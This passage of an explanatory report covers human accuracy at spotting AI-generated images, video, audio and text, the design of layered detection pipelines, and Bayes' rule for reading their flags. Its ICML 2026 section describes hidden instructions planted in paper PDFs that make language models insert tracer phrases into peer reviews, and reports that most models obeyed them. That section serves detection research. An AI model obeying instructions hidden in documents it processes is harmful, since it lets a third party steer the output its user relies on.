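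Neither pooled figure can be used directly in a pipeline model, because both combine very different experiments. In *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that the measures varied so much that the results were hard to compare.

### Older and newer generators

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people with software, giving separate accuracy rates for synthetic and real content. In the first study, 2,203 undergraduates rated still faces and recognised 31% of the synthetic ones and 67% of the real ones, while a neural network recognised 97% of each. In the second, 1,901 undergraduates watched ten-second videos and recognised 50% of the deepfakes and 75% of the real videos. The better of two video detectors recognised 83% of the deepfakes but only 14% of the real videos, so people did better overall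 in this study.

The reversal is probably due largely to the choice of software and test items. Earlier work had shown that the image detector was well suited to this type of synthetic face, whereas the video detectors had not been trained on the dataset the videos came from. The items were also old. The faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator published in 2020, and the videos came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 collection made largely by altering real footage, for example by swapping faces.

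*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov et al., 2026) tested how well people detect clips from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips, each showing one person speaking. They identified 52.6% of the new synthetic clips (sensitivity), compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two datasets made mainly with face-swapping and face-animation tools. They recognised about three quarters of the real clips (specificity) in all three sets.

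That 52.6% is an average, and detection rates varied widely between generators. Viewers caught 76.5% of clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 made from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they could barely distinguish these LTX clips from real footage.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, in which 20 reviewers judged videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The reviewers flagged 60.3% of the generated videos and 22.8% of the real ones as synthetic. The share of generated videos they flagged ranged from 40.7% for the generator Seedance 2.0 to 75.8% for OmniWeaving.

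The technique used to make a clip does not reliably predict how hard it is to recognise as synthetic. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found that viewers recognised 79% of clips animated from a still image but 43% of those generated from text. Shykula and colleagues found that viewers recognised the text-generated clips more often for two of the three models they tested with both techniques.

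Results for still images depend just as much on which images are selected. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult cases from the generator Midjourney, and people scored 54%. Kim and colleagues used portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 had made to match real photographs, and 1,667 adults averaged 85%. Although these adults had a narrow task and four practice trials with feedback, average accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties.

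In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played English and Mandarin speech clips to 529 people. Those who judged one clip at a time correctly identified 73% of the synthetic clips and 68% of the real ones. The synthetic clips came from VITS, a synthesiser already behind the state of the art, so newer voices may be much harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

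The next table puts these results on one scale. The *d*′ values follow from the overall rates using the formula above.

| What people judged | Se | Sp | *d*′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StyleGAN2 faces | 0.31 | 0.67 | −0.1 |
| Mixed media in an imitation feed | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge videos | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Public-speaking clips, 2025–26 generators | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
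| Crisis videos | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| VITS speech | 0.73 | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits | 0.85 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| *Running example* | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.8 |

Only the portrait viewers told real from synthetic content better than the platform's hypothetical reviewers. If viewers of the public-speaking clips had flagged only 10% of the real ones, they would have caught about 30% of the synthetic ones. The running example therefore assumes that reviewers have some skill or training, or that the images are easier to judge than the latest video.

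### Experienced readers of AI text

Readers who often used language models for writing were much better at detecting AI-written text in one study. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them AI-written, and to explain each verdict. Four readers who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones.

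The experienced readers knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused. The others distrusted any fancy vocabulary or neutral tone, which many human journalists also use. Over five rounds, a majority vote of the five experienced readers misclassified one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanised" to disguise their origin.

Individual skill did not always carry over to a new model. One of the five readers caught at least 87% of the synthetic articles in each round that used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same reader caught 17% of articles from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the humanised o1-pro articles. The other four still did well on o1-pro.

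Russell and colleagues found their first expert by chance among five initial readers, then recruited four people with similar backgrounds. This shows that very good readers exist, but five people are too few to show how common such readers are. The study used language models from 2024, and there seems to be no comparable test with 2026 models, so a platform should not assume that experienced readers would still catch 93%.

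### What improves review

#### Training and practice

Training usually helps a little, though part of the apparent gain may come from people becoming more suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, an experiment with 184 people, a short session raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Participants got better at recognising synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones. Mai and colleagues played some listeners five examples of synthetic speech before the test, which improved their confidence-weighted accuracy by 3.8 points.

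*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Analysts learned to spot five categories of visual flaw from 50 synthetic images and only seven real ones. Their *d*′ rose by 0.36, while the shift in their threshold was small and not statistically significant. The threshold was worth checking because training on so few real images could have taught them to answer "AI" more often. If the platform's reviewers gained as much and still flagged 10% of authentic images, their sensitivity would rise from 0.70 to about 0.81.

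Practice without feedback seems to improve detection little. Listeners in Mai and colleagues' study were no better after 20 clips than at the start, and Pavão saw limited improvement among people who repeated the image test. General familiarity with synthetic media also made no significant difference in *As Good as a Coin Toss*.

#### Extra time

Looking or listening for longer doesn't reliably help. Mai and colleagues found almost no relationship between accuracy and how often people replayed a clip or how long they spent on the whole task. The study compared people who chose their own pace, so it doesn't prove that a strict time limit is harmless, but it suggests that reviewers need something useful to do with extra time.

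#### Tracing the source

It helps to know where an item came from. A reviewer can run a reverse image search, look for the original post or check for other footage of the event. In the Reddit community Elmas studied, only 4% of the comments that gave reasons cited such a check, but 21% of the summaries of whole discussions did. Apparently, one member who found the source could settle an argument the others were having about visual details such as fingers and shadows.

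Members used source checks mostly to argue that an item was real, so these checks may be especially good at preventing false positives. This evidence is indirect because most of the summaries were about posts whose origin nobody had confirmed. Searches also take much longer than the ten seconds per image assumed earlier, and a new synthetic image may have no source to find.

A genuine sample for comparison can also help reviewers. When Mai and colleagues played a real and a synthetic recording of the same sentence, listeners picked out the synthetic one 86% of the time. Reviewers rarely have a real recording of the same sentence, but a fraud investigator may have other genuine samples of the person's voice.

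#### Pooling judgements

The largest improvement in the speech study came from averaging several people's answers. To measure it, Mai and colleagues combined each verdict with the listener's confidence to give every clip a suspicion score. They calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lax. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic clip gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so it is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

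Individual listeners' scores had an AUROC of about 74%. Averaging the scores for each clip raised this to about 95%, because it cancels out errors that differ from person to person, such as those caused by one listener's dislike of a particular pause. But each average drew on roughly a dozen listeners or more, so averaging the scores of two or three reviewers is unlikely to produce the same gain. Sensitivity also depends on the threshold the platform chooses, so an AUROC of 95% doesn't mean that reviewers would catch 95% of synthetic clips.

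Averaging reviewers' judgments can't remove mistakes they all make, and some generated videos convince nearly everyone. Liang and colleagues found 633 generated videos, out of about 16,000, that all five assigned reviewers called real. If each reviewer had independently called each video real at the average rate of 34%, only about 70 would have fooled all five.

A bias that reviewers share can make a majority vote less accurate. In the Reddit data, the majority was right on nine of the 20 posts with three reasoned verdicts, and most of its errors were real posts that it called AI. With four or more verdicts, it was right on 85% of 27 posts. These samples are small, but they are a reason to correct a shared bias before paying for more votes.

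### Lay viewers, moderators and forensic experts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, online volunteers and paid survey participants. Their results are a reasonable guide to what the public will notice, and perhaps to how new staff would do on their first day.

There is much less evidence on paid moderators, and public tests of them under normal working conditions are hard to find. The intelligence analysts do a different job, and Russell and colleagues' freelancers had time to write a paragraph about every article. A moderator may see thousands of items a week under a time quota, but can consult account histories and user reports. Moderators could do better than students because of practice, or worse because of fatigue.

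There is also little evidence on how well forensic experts detect synthetic content. Their work may include examining the file, comparing it with known recordings and tracing its source, so a test in which people only view a clip and judge whether it is synthetic does not measure their performance. A platform should not assume that an expert unit has a sensitivity of 0.95 based only on its members' job titles.

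Some skills seem to help. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that people with exceptional face-recognition ability were better than others at detecting synthetic faces from an older type of generator. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite a study in which people familiar with microscope images of tissue were better at spotting artificial ones. Subject knowledge may therefore help as much as a general course on deepfakes, at least for specialised material.

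### Testing one's own reviewers

Since reviewers' accuracy in published studies ranges from chance to nearly perfect, a platform should test its own reviewers before entering a figure in the model. The test needs synthetic items that the platform generated or confirmed through an investigation, and authentic items whose origin it can document. Both sets should cover similar subjects. If every flood picture in the test is synthetic, for example, reviewers may learn to judge pictures by their subject. If reviewers will mostly see images that the provenance check did not flag, the synthetic test images should be ones it did not flag either.

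Test items should go through the platform's normal upload process before reviewers see them. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that people's accuracy fell significantly when images had been sent over the internet or re-digitised. People felt at least somewhat certain about 52% of their answers for original images, 38% for images sent over the internet and 23% for re-digitised images.

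Reviewers should then work at their usual speed with their usual tools, ideally on test items hidden in the ordinary queue, because people may behave differently when synthetic items are rare or when they can see a machine's verdict. A suspicion rating from 1 to 10 is more useful than a yes or no because the platform can calculate sensitivity and specificity at each threshold and choose one without repeating the test.

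With 400 synthetic images and a true sensitivity of 0.70, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. With 1,000 authentic images and a specificity of 0.90, it is about two points. These margins assume a different image for each judgement. If 20 reviewers all judge the same 20 synthetic images, the 400 judgements cover only 20 images. The platform should also spread the work over many reviewers, since one person like the reader who missed the o1-pro articles could distort a small test.

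Reviewers' measured sensitivity, like the read rate, depends on the mix of generators in the test. Suppose reviewers catch 77% of images from one generator and 25% from another. If the images are evenly split between the two, sensitivity is 0.51. If four fifths come from the second generator, the same reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.35.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which covers Kim and colleagues' original experiment with 1,667 adults, describes detection as changing over time because generators improve and viewers learn new cues. The platform should therefore date its estimates and repeat the test when a new generator becomes popular.

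## Choosing how to connect the layers

In the invented platform, the provenance check has a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.999, and the reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. How well the two layers work together also depends on what the platform does when they disagree. Under the confirmation rule, the platform treats an image as synthetic only if both layers flag it. Under the either-layer rule, one flag is enough. With the same software and staff, the confirmation rule finds 31.5% of synthetic images and the either-layer rule finds 83.5%, but the either-layer rule also wrongly flags about a thousand times as many authentic images.

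### The formulas for two layers

The effect of each rule is clearest if we assume that the layers err independently. The second layer then flags the same share of synthetic images whether or not the first layer flagged them, and the same holds for authentic images. Ausvet's *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, an online calculator for animal disease testing, makes the same assumption. Real layers often miss the same images, so their results need a correction.

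Under the confirmation rule, the first layer flags a share Se₁ of the synthetic images, and the second agrees about a share Se₂ of those. A false flag requires both layers to be wrong about the same authentic image. So

Se = Se₁ × Se₂

Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

Under the either-layer rule, the pipeline misses a synthetic image only if both layers miss it, and passes an authentic image only if both layers pass it:

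Se = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)

Sp = Sp₁ × Sp₂

Each added layer therefore increases misses under the confirmation rule and false flags under the either-layer rule. If three layers each had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, requiring all three to agree would find only 51% of synthetic images and wrongly flag one authentic image in 8,000. Accepting a flag from any one layer would find 99% of synthetic images but wrongly flag 14% of authentic ones.

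Some limits hold even when the layers are not independent. A pipeline that flags an item only when every layer flags it can't find more synthetic content than its least sensitive layer would find alone. A pipeline that flags an item when any layer does will raise at least as many false flags as its least specific layer would alone.

The order of the layers affects how much work is needed, but not these results. According to Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, the second test is unnecessary after a negative first result under an "and" rule, or after a positive one under an "or" rule. Under the confirmation rule, the platform needs 9,980 human reviews a day if it runs the provenance check first, and would need a million if the reviewers went first.

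### Three designs for the invented platform

In design (a), reviewers see only the images that the provenance check flags, and the platform acts if they confirm the flag. In design (b), the platform acts on every flag from the check, sends all the other images to reviewers, and acts on their flags too. In design (c), the platform also acts on every flag from the check, but a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 screens the remaining images, and reviewers see only the ones it flags. Using a cheap layer to select the work for an expensive one is called triage.

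| Design | Synthetic images found | Sensitivity | False flags | Human reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Provenance check alone | 9,000 | 45.0% | 980 | 0 |
| (a) Reviewers confirm the check's flags | 6,300 | 31.5% | 98 | 9,980 |
| (b) Reviewers see everything the check passes | 16,700 | 83.5% | 98,882 | 990,020 |
| (c) Classifier selects, reviewers confirm | 15,160 | 75.8% | 5,875 | 57,751 |

Design (c) uses both rules. An image that the check passes counts as synthetic only if the classifier and a reviewer agree, and the either-layer rule then joins that pair to the provenance check:

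Se = 0.45 + 0.55 × (0.80 × 0.70) = 0.758

Sp = 0.999 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.994

Design (b) finds the most synthetic images, but few platforms could run it. At ten seconds an image, reviewing would take about 344 eight-hour shifts a day, and the reviewers would wrongly flag 97,902 authentic images to find 7,700 synthetic ones. Design (c) takes about 20 shifts a day. It finds 1,540 fewer synthetic images than (b) and wrongly flags 93,000 fewer authentic ones. Of the 4,840 synthetic images it misses, 2,200 are never reviewed because the classifier doesn't flag them, and 2,640 are images that reviewers see but judge authentic.

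How much work triage saves reviewers depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study of deepfake videos, the better of the two detectors classified only 14% of the real videos as real. A classifier with that specificity would send reviewers about 842,000 authentic images a day, so triage would achieve very little.

With the specificity assumed here, the classifier is better than the reviewers at both detecting synthetic images and avoiding false flags. If the platform acted on every classifier flag without human review, it would find 89% of synthetic images and raise 49,931 false flags, both better than design (b). Reviewers are still useful in design (c) because they remove 44,056 of the classifier's false flags, though they also remove 2,640 correct ones.

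### When confirmation is worth the extra misses

Design (a), in which a person checks each image the software flags, finds fewer synthetic images than the provenance check does alone. Reviewers dismiss 882 of the check's 980 wrong flags but also 2,700 of its 9,000 correct ones, so the platform loses about three correct flags for each wrong one it removes. The 11,000 synthetic images that the check passed never reach a reviewer, so sensitivity would be only 0.45 even if reviewers made no mistakes.

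Part of the problem is that reviewers are overruling readable marks based on their impression of the picture, which is much weaker evidence. They could do more good by checking the flag itself, for instance by looking at whether the signed record matches the picture, or whether AI made the whole image or only retouched part of it. If they upheld 98% of correct flags this way and still dismissed 90% of wrong ones, sensitivity would fall only from 0.45 to 0.44, and the platform would still have just 98 false flags.

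Design (a) can be the right choice despite its 2,700 extra misses when a flag leads to punishment. If the platform suspends the account behind every flagged image, using the check alone could wrongly suspend 980 people a day. Requiring confirmation cuts that to 98. More synthetic images then stay up unlabelled, which may be tolerable if most of them are harmless.

### The ICML 2026 peer review case

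In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a confirmation design to enforce a ban on AI-written peer reviews. The conference receives over 24,000 papers a year and relies on some 17,000 researchers to review them. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers divided reviewers between two policies. One banned any use of large language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said they were fine with both policies.

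The organisers then hid instructions in the PDF of every submitted paper, invisible to a person reading it but readable by a language model processing the file. The instructions were to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers had drawn at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. If a review by someone under the ban contained both phrases, the system flagged it, and a person then inspected it.

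This trap lets a conference create its own mark, because the conference controls the file that a careless reviewer will upload. A platform depends on the generator's company having added a watermark.

#### Why false flags were so unlikely

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), and its guarantee on the false-flag rate doesn't depend on how people write. The organisers choose a paper's two phrases at random from 170,000, without regard to the review. If a human-written review contains 20 of those 170,000 phrases, the chance that both chosen phrases are among the 20 is about (20 / 170,000)², or one in 72 million. If all of ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews were like this, the chance of any false flag would be about 0.1%.

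The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false flag in a whole set of tests. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it as 0.0001 for the reviews written under the ban. This is a far stricter standard than a specificity of 0.999, which would allow about 80 false flags in 80,000 reviews.

Drawing new phrases for each paper matters as much as the size of the dictionary. Dao and colleagues showed that a text watermark with one fixed key can keep flagging the same kind of human writing. If the phrases change with every paper, a reviewer with unusual writing habits is no more likely to match the next pair than the last.

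Rao and colleagues tested a version in which the hidden text is an instruction to include a made-up citation, drawn from 109,989 possibilities. They searched 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT existed, for all of those citations and found about 320 matches, or 0.032 per review. Each match had a 1 in 109,989 chance of being the citation drawn for that paper. Adding up those chances gives a family-wise error rate of at most 320 / 109,989, or 0.3%.

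They then planted 100 marked reviews in the set. With the family-wise error rate capped at 1%, their test found all 100, and with a cap of 0.1% it found 92. It raised no false flags in either case. With a smaller set of 1,200 possible opening phrases and a 1% cap, the test found only six of the 100, because it had to discard many reviews and a few phrases to keep the error rate under the cap.

#### What happened to the reviewers

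The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of each person's reviews contained the phrases. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person designated to review other papers in return for each paper's consideration had broken the ban.

Rejecting a paper over a colleague's conduct is a heavy penalty, which is why the organisers put so much weight on avoiding false flags. The human inspection served only to rule out cases in which an honest reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it in the review. The inspectors didn't have to guess whether the prose sounded artificial, so they probably dismissed very few correct flags, unlike the reviewers in design (a).

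#### What the trap missed

Nobody knows the trap's sensitivity. Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tested whether current language models would obey the hidden instructions, and most did so over 80% of the time. But the trap also works only if the reviewer gave the model the PDF and both phrases survived any editing, which the test did not measure. The organisers say that the trap was public knowledge for almost the entire review period and was not hard to get around. They think it may have caught only some of the most careless cases, in which reviewers pasted a model's output straight into the form.

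Small technical choices can change the result a lot. In Rao and colleagues' tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, an instruction in white text put the made-up citation into 98.6% of reviews on average. When the researchers disguised the instruction with a special font, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed it only 3% of the time. At least 94% of the citations survived when another model paraphrased the review, but none of the fixed opening phrases did.

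The best clue to the number of misses is an anonymous survey that ICML held afterwards. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5% of the responding reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway. If that share held for everyone under the ban, the 506 reviewers caught would be fewer than half of the rule-breakers if the ban covered more than about 4,500 people. It may well have, since there were 17,000 reviewers in all.

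This comparison is rough. Only 1,486 reviewers across both policies answered the survey, and they may not be typical. Some will have used a model in ways that leave no phrases in the review, such as asking it to explain a theorem. The trap could therefore have caught a good share of the wholly machine-written reviews while missing most breaches of the ban.

Those misses may have done the conference little harm. ICML assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random, and Dudík found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. The experiment can't show how a fully AI-written review compares with a human one, because so many people broke the rules under both policies. But it suggests that an undetected breach usually did far less damage than a wrongful rejection would have, and confirmation makes sense when that is the case.

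Hidden traps can also cause errors that the 0.0001 doesn't cover. NeurIPS, another conference, put similar hidden instructions in its papers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found them while converting a PDF to Word and at first rejected the paper, thinking its authors had planted them. Auer also objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who developed the method with Rao and led its use at ICML, said researchers there had supported it overwhelmingly. Another NeurIPS reviewer, Sara Atito, saw the same prompt in all four of her assigned papers. If the requested phrases were also the same, NeurIPS lost the protection of drawing new phrases at random for each paper.

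### A mammography trial that let a score set the amount of reading

Confirmation suits a conference that can tolerate many misses, which cancer screening can't. A large Swedish trial has tested a different way to combine software with human readers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

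The software also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or higher, and radiologists looked at these marks after reading the images without them. A radiologist always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, which are those found between screening rounds or within two years.

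| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost no extra false positives. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise by more than 20%. They were 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that the new arrangement was no worse by the trial's standard, but it doesn't establish that the arrangement reduced interval cancers.

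The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference of 11, but screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some will be valuable early finds, and others may never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths. The problem is worse for a platform, because many of the synthetic images it misses will never be discovered.

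#### Why so much less reading was enough

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues found that among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the 7% of mammograms with an AI score of 10 contained 208 of the AI group's 244 detected cancers. Radiologists read 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers in them.

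Given those numbers, a screening programme might stop having radiologists read the low-scoring mammograms, just as design (c) skips human review of the images its classifier passes. The Swedish trial did not test this, but *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study of 13,896 examinations with extra cancer cases added, estimates the effect. Skipping examinations with scores of 1 to 5 would remove 54% of examinations from the radiologists' work, along with 1.6% of the cancers they had found at screening and 24.3% of the interval cancers. Radiologists had already missed the interval cancers, so skipping these examinations would lose little compared with current practice, but it would remove any chance of a radiologist finding those cancers at screening.

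Human decisions also mattered at the high-risk end of the scale. The software labelled 655 mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women. Recalling the other 400 automatically, as the software's customers might reasonably have wanted, could have increased the AI group's false positives by up to about half.

#### What the readers knew

The formulas for independent layers don't apply to this trial, because the radiologists could see the AI score before they read the image. Lång and colleagues chose this design because they expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when the score was high and raise fewer false alarms when it was low. In terms of signal detection theory, the score lets a radiologist use a lower threshold where cancers are common and a higher one where they are rare.

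An earlier pooled analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that two readers detect 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader does, so moving most women to a single reader should have missed some cancers. The AI's scores and marks seem to have more than made up for that loss. But the trial introduced triage, scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Showing people the software's results also risks leading them to follow its mistakes. Sánchez describes smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's results. The study used an either-layer rule to choose cases for a human decision, so a high AI score sent a mammogram to a consensus conference even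 if neither radiologist had selected it.

The part of the Swedish design most worth copying for the platform is its use of a score to allocate human review. The platform can't copy the whole design, because even one human review of every unmarked image would take as many reviews as design (b). If it shows reviewers the classifier's score, it should also measure how well the reviewers and classifier perform together, since their separate error rates won't predict the combined result.

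### Matching the design to the cost of each error

Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series* advises veterinarians that they should require agreement between tests when a false positive is the worse mistake, and accept any positive result when a false negative is worse, as when a programme is trying to eradicate a disease. We can use the platform's numbers to say how much worse.

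Moving from the provenance check alone to design (a) adds 2,700 misses and removes 882 false flags. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages, that is worthwhile only if one false flag does as much harm as 2,700 / 882, or about 3.1, misses. The same calculation for the other designs gives this guide:

| Harm from one false flag | Design with the least total harm |
|---|---|
| More than 3.1 misses | (a) Reviewers confirm the check's flags |
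| 1.3 to 3.1 misses | Provenance check alone |
| 0.06 to 1.3 misses | (c) Classifier selects, reviewers confirm |
| Less than 0.06 misses | Act on any flag from the check or classifier, without review |

Design (b) is absent because the classifier does better than the reviewers on both kinds of error. On a platform with no usable classifier, (b) would do less harm than the check alone if one miss were as bad as about 13 false flags and the platform could find the staff. All the cut-offs depend on the base rate and the layers' error rates, so a platform should recalculate them from its own figures. The reviewer time a design needs can also rule it out, even if it looks good in the table.

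A platform should do this calculation for the images it most wants to stop. In the earlier example, the provenance check catches only 150 of the 1,000 deceptive images a day. Design (a) would confirm 105 of them. Design (c) would find about 626 of the 1,000 if the classifier and reviewers did as well on deceptive images as on others, which is probably optimistic. A design that seems adequate for synthetic images in general can therefore miss most of the deceptive ones.

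A platform can also use different rules for different actions. It could label everything that design (c) flags, since a wrong label is annoying but easy to correct. It could suspend an account only when a reviewer has also confirmed the provenance check's flag. This would take 67,731 reviews a day, or about 24 shifts. The platform would label 75.8% of synthetic images, and at most 98 of its 5,875 false flags a day could lead to a suspension.

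## Working out what a flag or a pass means

In design (c), where a classifier chooses which unmarked images the reviewers see, the platform acts on 21,035 images a day, and 72% of them are synthetic. Images that the provenance check flags are synthetic 90% of the time, while unmarked images that a reviewer flags are synthetic only 56% of the time. An image that a reviewer clears is still more likely to be synthetic than an ordinary upload. All of these figures come from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

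### The probability that a flagged item is synthetic

Write π for the base rate. True flags make up π × Se of all items, because the layer flags a share Se of the synthetic ones. False flags make up (1 − π) × (1 − Sp). PPV is the true flags divided by all the flags:

PPV = π × Se / [π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)]

For the provenance check, true flags are 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009 of all images and false flags are 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098. The PPV is therefore 0.009 / 0.00998, or 90%. The next table keeps the sensitivity at 0.45 and varies the prevalence and the false positive rate.

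| Base rate | PPV if the false-positive rate is 0.1% | PPV if it is 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 31% | 4% |
| 2% | 90% | 48% |
| 20% | 99% | 92% |

Higher sensitivity does little to make up for extra false alarms. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector that finds 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of authentic ones. At a base rate of 1%, only about 48% of its flags are correct. The platform's provenance check finds half as many synthetic items, but 82% of its flags would be correct at the same base rate.

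The same thing happens with real image detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector with an ensemble of several detectors. At a base rate of 1%, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

Bayes' rule is easier to use by hand with odds. The odds that an item is synthetic after a flag equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp). For the provenance check, this ratio is 0.45 / 0.001 = 450. At a base rate of 2%, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to about 9:1. If fewer than about one image in 450 is synthetic, most flags are wrong, and the check is no longer useful as sole evidence.

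People who test a detector on one collection and use it on another often forget that its positive predictive value (PPV) depends on how common true cases are in the collection. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose PPV averaged 95.5% on two collections in which 82% and 100% of the items were true cases. In a third collection, where only 10.5% of the items were true cases, its PPV was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted using Bayes' rule.

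*Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that readers can't treat a score such as "98% AI-generated" as the probability that AI wrote an essay unless they know what base rate the developer assumed when calibrating it. For example, suppose a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all the essays are AI-generated, 95% of the flagged essays will be too, but if only 1% of all the essays are AI-generated, that share falls to about 16%.

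### The probability after a missing mark

The same reasoning applies to images that the provenance check passes. The check misses a share 1 − *c* × *r* of the synthetic images, ignoring the few it flags by accident, and passes a share Sp of the authentic ones. So

P(synthetic, given no mark found) = π × (1 − *c* × *r*) / [π × (1 − *c* × *r*) + (1 − π) × Sp]

For the running example, this gives the 1.1% found earlier. The likelihood ratio when no mark is found is 0.55 / 0.999, or about 0.55, compared with 450 when a mark is found.

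A missing mark is weak evidence that an image is authentic because the check passes nearly all authentic images and more than half of the synthetic ones. If 40% of synthetic images never had a mark, even perfect reading of the rest would lower the probability that a passed image is synthetic only to 0.8%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require finding about 95% of all synthetic images, which would take coverage and a read rate of around 0.975 each.

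A failure to find evidence of manipulation is very weak evidence of authenticity, although *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* states that it is not evidence. On the platform, 98.9% of unmarked images are authentic, compared with 98% of all images.

The difference matters more when someone already has reason to be suspicious. Suppose a journalist thinks a photograph of an explosion is as likely to be synthetic as real. If the check performs at its average level, a missing mark lowers the probability that the photograph is synthetic from 50% to about 35%. If the check catches only 15% of deceptive images, as in the earlier example, the probability falls only to 46%.

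### How the base rate changes from layer to layer

Each layer changes the mix of images that reaches the next one. In design (c), assuming that the layers err independently, a day looks like this:

| Group of images | Number | Synthetic | Share synthetic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All uploads | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2.0% |
| No mark found | 990,020 | 11,000 | 1.1% |
| No mark, passed by the classifier | 932,269 | 2,200 | 0.2% |
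| No mark, flagged by the classifier (the reviewers' queue) | 57,751 | 8,800 | 15.2% |
| Flagged by a reviewer | 11,055 | 6,160 | 55.7% |
| Cleared by a reviewer | 46,696 | 2,640 | 5.7% |

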